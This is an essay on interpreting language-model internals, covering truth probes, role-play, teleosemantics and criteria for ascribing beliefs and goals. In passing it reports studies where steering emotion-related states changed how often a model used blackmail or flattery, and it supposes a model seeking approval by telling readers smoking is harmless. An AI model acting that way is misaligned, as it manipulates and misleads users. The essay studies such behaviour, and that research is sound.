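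Deference could solve the problem of distance, since someone who learns "Laos" from a teacher then uses it to refer to the country, not to the teacher's beliefs about it. But deference applies to words, and the state we want to interpret is a pattern of activations, not a word in any community's language. The pattern might inherit a content from the words it helps the model use. Deference also seems to require a willingness to be corrected by people who know better, and a chatbot that gives in to everyone, expert or not, doesn't clearly meet this requirement.

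### Four contents for one feature

In many language models, researchers have found a direction in the activations along which true sentences score higher than false ones. The content of this direction might be "true", but it might instead be "widely believed", "true and easily checked" or "true in this text". Sentences that researchers usually test, such as "The city of Paris is in France", have either all four of these properties or none, so telling the four apart requires sentences that have only some of them.

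First we should check that the feature isn't just a reaction to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on words and short phrases alone, with no access to a model. The classifier was trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish words, where its accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. Published probes for two Llama-2 models had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test. The probes therefore detect something that the words and short phrases don't reveal, but it could still be any of the four contents.

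**Widely believed.** Most of what people widely believe about simple subjects such as cities is true, so we need popular errors to separate these two contents. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some of the best evidence. It compares false statements that people of some past era would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, with false statements they would have rejected. The researchers trained one probe to tell true statements from false ones and another to tell the two kinds of false statement apart. The cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.003, so they were almost exactly at right angles. The model therefore seems to represent whether a claim is true separately from whether people of that era would have endorsed it.

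This is good evidence against "believed at the time", but a feature for what most people believe now would also give the aether a low score, since hardly anyone still believes in it. To rule that out, we need misconceptions that are still popular. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that pushing a model's activations along truth-related directions made its answers more truthful on questions that tend to attract such misconceptions. If the directions had tracked popular opinion, the push should have made the answers worse. But the researchers had used questions of this kind to find the directions, so a direction found using only sentences about cities could still track popular opinion.

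**True and easily checked.** In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied how much work it takes to check a statement. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities. This is impressive because the two kinds of statement share almost no subject matter.

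The probes failed on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. So the activations did contain information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

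The feature may mean "true and easily checked", or the model may not have done the counting by the end of the sentence and so had no settled view for a truth feature to show. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes should allow for this second possibility by classifying statements as true, false or neither. A probe with only two categories has to label a statement true or false even if the model has no view about it.

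We could distinguish between these explanations by having the model write out its count before we read the feature. If the feature means "true", it should then separate true lists from false ones. If it means "true and easily checked", it should not, unless writing out the count has made the list easy to check. We could test for that by adding more cities. Poulis and colleagues did not compare their probes with the models' answers, and they tested only models with two to nine billion parameters. The failure might disappear in larger models or in ones trained to reason.

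Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 along which right answers to factual questions scored higher than wrong ones. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. After that, wrong answers to new science questions scored higher than right ones. This suggests that the direction had marked the answer the model was supposed to give in a given conversation.

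They therefore looked for a better direction that picked out factual answers both in ordinary conversation and on opposite day. Then they replayed two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, kept roughly the same scores. But for questions about the conversation's topic, the scores reversed, and false answers came out as more factual. This happened even though the model had only read the conversations, which a different source had written.

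The stability of the general answers is compatible with "true in this text". Readers assume that a story's world matches the real one unless the text suggests otherwise, so London is the capital of England in the Sherlock Holmes stories even if none of them mentions it. Similarly, a conversation about chakras gives no reason to change one's mind about sound. But a science fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly presented it as a story, which counts against "true in this text" because the claims were just as true in that text. "True according to whoever is speaking" fits better, and in a scripted argument between two models about their own consciousness, the feature swung back and forth as the sides took turns.

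### The world or human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue against ascribing contents about the world to language models. A state represents what selection favoured it for tracking. The first stage of training, called pre-training, rewards a model only for predicting text, so the paper concludes that its states represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning then rewards answers that people approve of, so the states come to represent what people believe. On this account a truth feature would at best mean "people believe this". (The paper adds that a model may not need contents about the world in order to understand things.)

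Evidence about how truth features arise may not support the first part. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments by Ravfogel and others on small artificial tasks, which suggest that a truth direction can develop simply because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. This pattern itself needs an explanation. A careful writer's statements are mostly true because she has checked them against the world, so a state that tracks the pattern may be tracking either truth or how careful the writer is.

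Goldstein and Levinstein have a good reply to the claim about pre-training. They argue that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein made much the same point with their comparison to evolution. Training rewarded the Othello network only for predicting moves, but its state for the square e4 helped it do so because that state tracked the disc there. The statistics of the move lists depend on the rules and the board, and a state that tracks the board is a compact way to predict them.

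The reply works less well for a general truth feature. What people write depends on the world only through their beliefs. When most writers are wrong about something, a state that tracks their opinion will predict their text better than one that tracks the facts. When they are right, both states predict equally well, so, as with the toad, success doesn't settle which of the two things is represented. Pre-training therefore favors representing what people believe, and favors representing the truth only where that helps predict what they will write.

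Fine-tuning might strengthen a model's connection with the world. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), at least some language models have states with meanings of their own, partly because fine-tuning selects answers for something besides how well they fit earlier text. If raters reward correct answers, states that track the facts help the model earn the reward. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the model then gets its connection with the world from the raters. They have seen cats and the model has not, and it can earn the reward by matching their judgments.

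I find this objection persuasive when a person judges the answer, but less so when the reward depends on whether the answer works, as when developers train models to write programs that pass tests. If most programmers have the same false belief about what a function does, a model that shares it will fail. So if a state helps the model write working programs, training would have selected it for tracking what the function does rather than what people think it does. We could look for false beliefs of this kind, check whether the truth feature tracks the facts or the common belief, and compare models before and after such training.

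Cappelen and Dever (2021) could reply differently. *Making AI Intelligible* describes SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives Lucie a credit score of 550, so she is refused a mortgage. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases to match human assessors' scores. By the ICML paper's reasoning, "550" should mean that an assessor would have given Lucie 550. Cappelen and Dever hold that the contents of such systems come from their causal history, but that existing causal theories need adapting because they rely too heavily on features peculiar to humans. They could say that the assessors' scores were already about creditworthiness and that training passed this subject on to the network, much as a teacher passes on the name "Laos" to a student.

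Which account is right makes a practical difference. Suppose the assessors were unfair to people who follow fans of French film on Twitter, and SmartCredit copied them. If its scores are about creditworthiness, Lucie's score is mistaken. If they are about what an assessor would say, her score may be accurate, and she should complain about how the bank uses it. We can't settle this just by showing that the network copies the assessors, because both accounts predict that. Giving the network records of which borrowers repaid their loans would be more informative. If it used the records to correct its scores, this would be some evidence that they were about creditworthiness all along, though we would have to rule out that the new data had changed their content.

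### The model and the characters it plays

A truth feature that misclassifies a statement may still correctly indicate whether the model accepts it. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. It suggests that the probes detect a model's judgment of what is true, which can differ from the truth, and reports that this judgment helps to predict whether the model will take back a wrong answer. If the feature marks which statements the model accepts, it is evidence about the model's attitude, and the content is still whatever the statement says, so this doesn't give us a fifth content to consider.

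But a language model can speak as many different characters, and a character, rather than the model, may be the one accepting the statement. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should understand a chatbot's remarks as role-play. A novelist can write "The sun goes round the earth" for a medieval monk without believing it herself. We would look for her own belief in what stays the same when she changes characters.

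Sturgeon and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin, and measured how far false beliefs from the character's era moved along the truth direction. On their scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert one of these beliefs, then tested whether it would stand by the claim when challenged and reason from it when answering questions.

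They compared three kinds of further training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, used a description of the character's outlook and had the model reflect on itself in character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad material, such as harmful medical advice, behaves badly in general.

| Further training | Move towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
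| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The misaligned model played no historical character. Its 0.28 is for false claims about historical atrocities, and its percentages cover false claims on thirteen kinds of topic.)

In the first row, the model spoke convincingly as Darwin but behaved like the novelist. When challenged, it often took back his false belief while still speaking in his voice. It stood by 65 per cent of the true statements that people of the era accepted, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. We can say that the model represented what Darwin believed, and so had a true belief about Darwin, but it would be a mistake to say that it believed in the aether.

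The other two rows are harder to interpret. The probe scores and the behaviour both changed, as expected if the model had come to accept the claims. But these kinds of training also rotated the truth direction. After emergent misalignment, the new direction had a cosine of about 0.58 with the old one, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each model. If the new direction differs in content from the old one, a higher score along it may not mean that the model is closer to believing the claim. For the misaligned models, this problem is less likely, because they found shifts at least as large with the original probe. For Open Character Training, they confirmed with the original probe that scores had risen for false beliefs from the era, but not that scores had fallen for modern truths.

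These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, where reading a conversation was enough to reverse the feature. The difference may be in the subject matter. The false beliefs that the model voiced as Darwin, such as belief in the aether, conflict with much of the text it learned from, but a question such as whether it has conscious experiences is about the character answering. If one character says "I am conscious" and another says "I am not", both may be right, and a model could represent both statements as true without contradicting itself. The claims about chakras are harder to explain this way, since they are false whoever makes them.

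We could test this by having two characters disagree, first about themselves and then about the boiling point of water, and reading the feature as each one speaks. If the reading changes with the speaker only when they talk about themselves, the feature marks what the model accepts, with "I" referring to whoever is speaking. If the reading also changes when they talk about water, the feature marks what the current speaker accepts. In that case, since the ordinary helpful assistant is also a speaker, a reading taken while it talks would show what the assistant believes, and the model might have no belief of its own about the water.

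## Using the constraints together

A truth probe can be accurate on simple facts and still follow whichever character is speaking, so passing one test doesn't show that it has found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging a state inside a language model by four criteria together:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
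- Coherence: the decoded beliefs respect logic, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects as different as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

They accept that many theories of belief require no such state. They look for one because they think language models' behaviour is limited evidence, while access to the models' internals is excellent.

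### Why one criterion is not enough

Accuracy alone is too weak a constraint because researchers can only test it on settled facts, and on those facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists. They can't test it on a sentence like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though we would like to know a model's opinion on sentences like this.

*JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models' probabilities for related questions fit together, shows that a model can score high on coherence without being accurate. One of its reference models ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. This model scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence but is right only as often as chance. A real model could bring its coherence close to 89.4 by flattening its probabilities enough, and its accuracy would not change because its preferred answers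 would stay the same. For example, taking square roots and rescaling turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.67 and 0.33.

Uniformity alone would not rule out a probe that detects the word "not", which works equally well on every subject, and use alone would not rule out a state that registers which language a text is in. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore require the model to use the state as a belief. In their example, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it is behaving as we should expect if the state was a belief. The test is harder to apply in general, because the effects of a belief depend on what else the model is doing. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one write different things,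 although both do better with more true beliefs.

All four criteria come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein give no weights for combining them. Suppose one probe classifies 95 per cent of simple statements correctly but only 60 per cent of negations, and another classifies 85 per cent of both. The criteria don't determine which is closer to reading beliefs. Averaging the scores would be a poor solution, because high scores for accuracy and coherence could hide that the model never uses the state. Reporting the four results separately and requiring some degree of use is more informative. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time, which matters if a truth reading can reverse during a conversation.

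### Uniformity and systematicity

Systematicity concerns the parts of a content, whereas uniformity concerns how a system marks the contents it accepts. Suppose a machine stores a million whole sentences, with a 1 beside each sentence it accepts and a 0 beside the rest. The machine is uniform, because we can read the digit the same way for every subject, but it is not systematic, because the sentences have no parts that recombine. A machine that recombines its contents freely but marks accepted sentences with a 1 in geography and a 0 in arithmetic is systematic but not uniform.

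Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. Without it, researchers can't read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the requirement to become easier to meet as methods improve. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better at later layers, perhaps because a model has to assess "A" and "B" before it can assess "A and B". If a theory told us which layer to read for each sentence, the model would still count as uniform.

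That seems reasonable, but it creates a loophole. "Read 1 as accepted in geography and 0 as accepted in arithmetic" is also a single method if we may write it as one rule. With enough clauses, we can make any collection of probes uniform, much as a flexible enough alignment map fits any algorithm. The requirement therefore rules something out only if we limit the method's complexity in advance or test it on a subject for which it has no clause.

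### Systematic error

The accuracy criterion allows a model with beliefs to make local errors, because it applies only to questions that the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a foreign speaker, whom we first assume to have true beliefs about rain and chairs, not about monetary policy. They start with true beliefs for practical reasons and postpone the search for systematic errors until they have a method that works.

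Suppose a probe does well on geography and everyday facts, then indicates that the model accepts a popular misconception about diet. If the model gives advice that follows from the misconception, and changing the internal state the probe reads changes the advice, we have good evidence of a false belief. But if the misconception had been in the original test set, the same reading would have counted against the probe.

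A coherent model can't be wrong about everything. If it believes that Paris is in Spain, it must also believe that Paris is in Spain or France, which is true. But it could still be wrong about every simple statement, in which case the accuracy criterion would deny that it had beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, as Lewis's principle of charity does, since whoever controls a model's training text could fill it with falsehoods. They prefer accuracy because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet, and because true beliefs explain success better. They allow that reasonableness might suit models trained on artificial text. We could check this by training a model on a consistent but false geography. If its internal state for sentences it accepts worked just like an ordinary model's, it would be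 odd to deny that it had beliefs.

### Four ascriptions compared

The following table adds recombination to the four criteria. In the last column, a model seems to have the goal because its answers rank outcomes that satisfy the goal above other outcomes. The entries for language models combine results from different models.

| Criterion | Thermostat: "it is cold" | Othello network: "black on e4" | Language model: "Paris is the capital of France" | Language model: a supposed goal |
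| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Passed | Passed | Passed on simple facts | No direct counterpart |
| Recombination | Failed | Partly passed: one disc can change alone | Passed for some facts in a prompt, doubtful for stored facts | Untested |
| Coherence | Consistent by design, but without logical combinations | Exclusion built into the probe, combinations untested | Mixed, especially with "not" | Passed for stated choices, mixed for real ones |
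| Uniformity | Untestable: only one subject | Failed for "black", passed for "mine" | Mixed across subjects | Mixed across contexts |
| Use | Passed | Passed | Some evidence, mostly from factual answers | Untested inside the network |

The thermostat has as many unqualified passes as the Othello network and more than the language model, but it passes easily because it has so few ways to fail. The Othello probe had to read 64 squares, and an edit to one disc had to produce a particular new set of legal moves. A language model can fail in many more ways because its supposed beliefs cover many more subjects.

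The Othello network fails uniformity for "black" because it records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe for black discs would have to reverse its direction every turn, which counts as using two methods by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, whereas a probe for "mine" can use the same direction throughout.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, applies the four criteria to emotion-related states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where accuracy has no direct counterpart because emotions aren't true or false. The nearest counterpart is whether the emotion is appropriate, which is a question about values. Goals aren't true or false either, so we can't check a goal probe against the facts. We could instead train models to pursue goals we choose and see whether the probe identifies them.

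Other researchers found that altering these emotion-related states changed how often the model used blackmail or flattery. Zare takes this as strong evidence that the states affect behavior, but not that they play the whole role of an emotion, which would also involve attention and memory. We should be equally careful with goals. A state that makes a model choose some outcome more often is a goal only if it also makes the model choose suitable means to that outcome, and different means when the model's beliefs change.

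Passing a test justifies a prediction about similar cases. The Othello probe has worked on many games, so we can expect it to work on others of the same kind. But its success doesn't show that "black on e4" is the only content that would have passed the test.

### Rivals that satisfy every constraint

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses this point against Chalmers's thought log. On a view in the tradition of Quine and Davidson, a system has whatever attitudes the best interpretation of its behaviour and internal organisation ascribes to it. The abstract argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint, so there might be no unique series of thoughts to log, and the entries would depend on the interpreter's earlier choices. It concludes that we must either reject this view of attitudes or find constraints strict enough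 to leave only one interpretation.

Davidson thought such indeterminacy was mostly harmless. In *What Is Present to the Mind?* (1989), he compared rival interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and having two scales doesn't make temperature any less real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took the same view of reshuffled names and predicates, like those we used for Laos, Peru and Italy.

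The comparison works when a fixed rule converts one interpretation into the other, as F = 1.8C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and both interpretations make the same predictions. Examples include swapping black and white throughout Othello and measuring a model's utilities on a scale from 40 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. A thought log could use either version as long as the version is labeled.

In one of Davidson's examples, someone calls emeralds "blue". We can interpret her as meaning green and being right about emeralds, or as meaning blue and being wrong about them. Davidson holds that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. But anyone who wanted to correct her would need to know whether to correct her vocabulary or her beliefs about emeralds. If a language model wrote that emeralds are blue, it might help to check whether its internal state for their colour resembles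 its state for the colour of grass or for the colour of the sky.

The reply fails when rival interpretations predict different behaviour in new situations. Suppose a model gives careful medical answers. One interpreter says it wants patients to recover, and another says it wants readers' approval and believes that careful answers earn it. The two interpretations make the same predictions until a reader wants to hear that smoking is harmless. No formula converts one interpretation into the other, and we can test them by seeing how the model answers that reader.

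An intervention also puts the system in a new situation. "The mouse wants cheese" and "the mouse goes towards cheese whatever it wants" may both fit everything an unaltered mouse does. If researchers could find a state that represents the value of cheese and reverse that value, the first account predicts that the mouse would turn away, and the second predicts that it would keep going.

### Real patterns and inner vehicles

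In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett calls Davidson's analogy flawed. He thinks two interpretations can make different predictions and still be equally good. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella. Suppose they each predict 100 of her decisions, agreeing on 80 and getting all of those right. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about ten, with no pattern in which of them is right. Both are right 90 per cent of the time and dismiss their mistakes as noise. According to Dennett, both have found real patterns, because both could get rich by betting on them, and no deeper fact determines which has described Ella's real beliefs. He accepts this even if one of the disputed decisions is a matter of life and death.

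Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is this good. Horoscopes, for example, don't predict well enough for anyone to get rich by betting on them. Interpreters can also refute their own interpretations by inventing ever stranger beliefs to explain failed predictions.

Dennett's example of a real pattern in a completely visible system is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to one simple rule. An arrangement of about 10¹³ squares could work as a computer that plays chess. Someone who recognised this could predict its behaviour by thinking about good chess moves, instead of calculating the states of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Researchers who can read every weight in a network are in a similar position, because the larger pattern is just as useful when they have all the details.

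Dennett concedes that a close look at Ella just before a disputed decision would favour one interpreter. But this would mean giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed and much more laborious method. That method is far less laborious with a network. Researchers could collect the 20 disputed cases and look for something in the activations that predicts which interpreter will be right. If they found it, they could improve on both interpretations. A thorough search that found nothing would be some evidence for Dennett's kind of indeterminacy.

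Jerry Fodor held a stronger view, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". On this view, beliefs are real only if they correspond to definite structures in the brain, whose effects other processes partly obscure. Dennett and Paul Churchland suspect that what lies behind a belief is less definite, and that putting it into words makes it look sharper than it is. Dennett illustrates the difference with two ways of producing a row of black and white bars, which give results that look much the same. One is to draw sharp bars and scatter random dots over them. The other is to start with blurred bars and repeatedly make small patches all black or all white, depending on which colour is in the majority.

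Researchers can sometimes find out which kind of process a network uses. The Othello network seems closer to Fodor's picture, because it keeps a readable state for each square. A language model that works out the peach's location only when asked is closer to the alternative, because the definite answer may not exist before the question.

Herrmann and Levinstein would find it much less useful to ascribe beliefs to a model that had no readable state for them. Dennett would continue to ascribe them as long as they predicted its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a precise description of behaviour can guide the search for its mechanism, but they don't decide whether beliefs need a particular kind of internal state. The pattern in the behaviour may be enough to predict familiar kinds of decision, but someone worried about unfamiliar situations has more reason to look for the state behind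 that pattern.

Chalmers's generalised attitudes are compatible with either view, since they don't require sentence-like symbols in the head. He expects researchers to refine categories such as belief and desire as they learn more. Because generalised attitudes require so little, researchers who ascribe them have to rely more on tests.

### Whether propositions are the right unit

Perhaps propositions are the wrong unit for describing a network. Churchland compared what a person says to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. He expected neuroscience eventually to replace talk of beliefs and desires with something better. Dennett thinks this expectation is only a hunch, since a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to use. Chalmers grants that an algorithmic description will often predict an AI system better, but he thinks it may be very hard for people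 to understand, may miss generalisations, and won't give the system's reasons.

A more specific objection is that a thought log would leave out information we need to predict the effects of edits. Suppose two networks answer yes when we ask whether the capital of France is either Paris or Lyon. The first has stored this answer separately from the fact that the capital is Paris. The second has stored only that fact and works out the answer when asked. A log of dispositional beliefs would have the same entry for both. But if we edit only the stored fact, so that both networks now name Marseille as the capital, the first still answers yes to the original question and the second answers no. Chalmers's mechanism logging could include this difference in storage, but the objector can fairly say that the explanation would then come from the mechanism.

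We could test this objection by giving one group of people a network's thought log and another group an equally long description of its mechanisms. Both groups would predict the network's behaviour in new cases and after edits. If the log helped no more than the mechanistic description, the ascriptions would explain nothing further. If the log helped more in ordinary cases and less after edits, we would know when to use each.

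### What to report

Researchers who claim that a network believes something should first say which maps from its states or answers to contents they allowed, and should choose these maps before seeing the results. Smolin and Wilder's hardest tests are a good model. They predict how likely a language model is to act from its inferred degree of belief *z* and the probability τ above which the prompt tells it to act:

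logit Pr(act) = α + β(logit *z* − logit τ),

where logit *x* is ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)). For example, suppose α is 0, β is 2 and the prompt sets τ at one third. The language model should then act 90 per cent of the time when its degree of belief is 0.6, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 0.2. The same α and β must work for all the equivalent ways of describing a decision. This leaves researchers little room to explain away an awkward answer.

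They should then test the map on cases they did not use to fit it. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on two subjects and used them to predict decisions in a third. They also predicted decisions when the prompts were worded in a new way. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in decisions. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the researchers fitted each kind of decision separately.

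The report should also mention any cases the researchers excluded. Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen of a model's answers. For Llama 3.1 70B playing Werewolf, that was 63 per cent of cases, and the model may have been less consistent in the rest.

Researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained network. This control is essential for probes and alignment maps, because researchers using a powerful map may find the proposed content even in random weights. It is less useful for studies of a model's answers, because an untrained language model produces gibberish. Weaker trained models are a better comparison for those studies.

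Finally, the report should list the rival contents that fit equally well and indicate which of them a further test could exclude. For the Othello network, further edits could distinguish "There is a black disc on e4" from "There is one of my discs on e4", but no test on lists of moves could exclude an interpretation that swaps black and white throughout the game.
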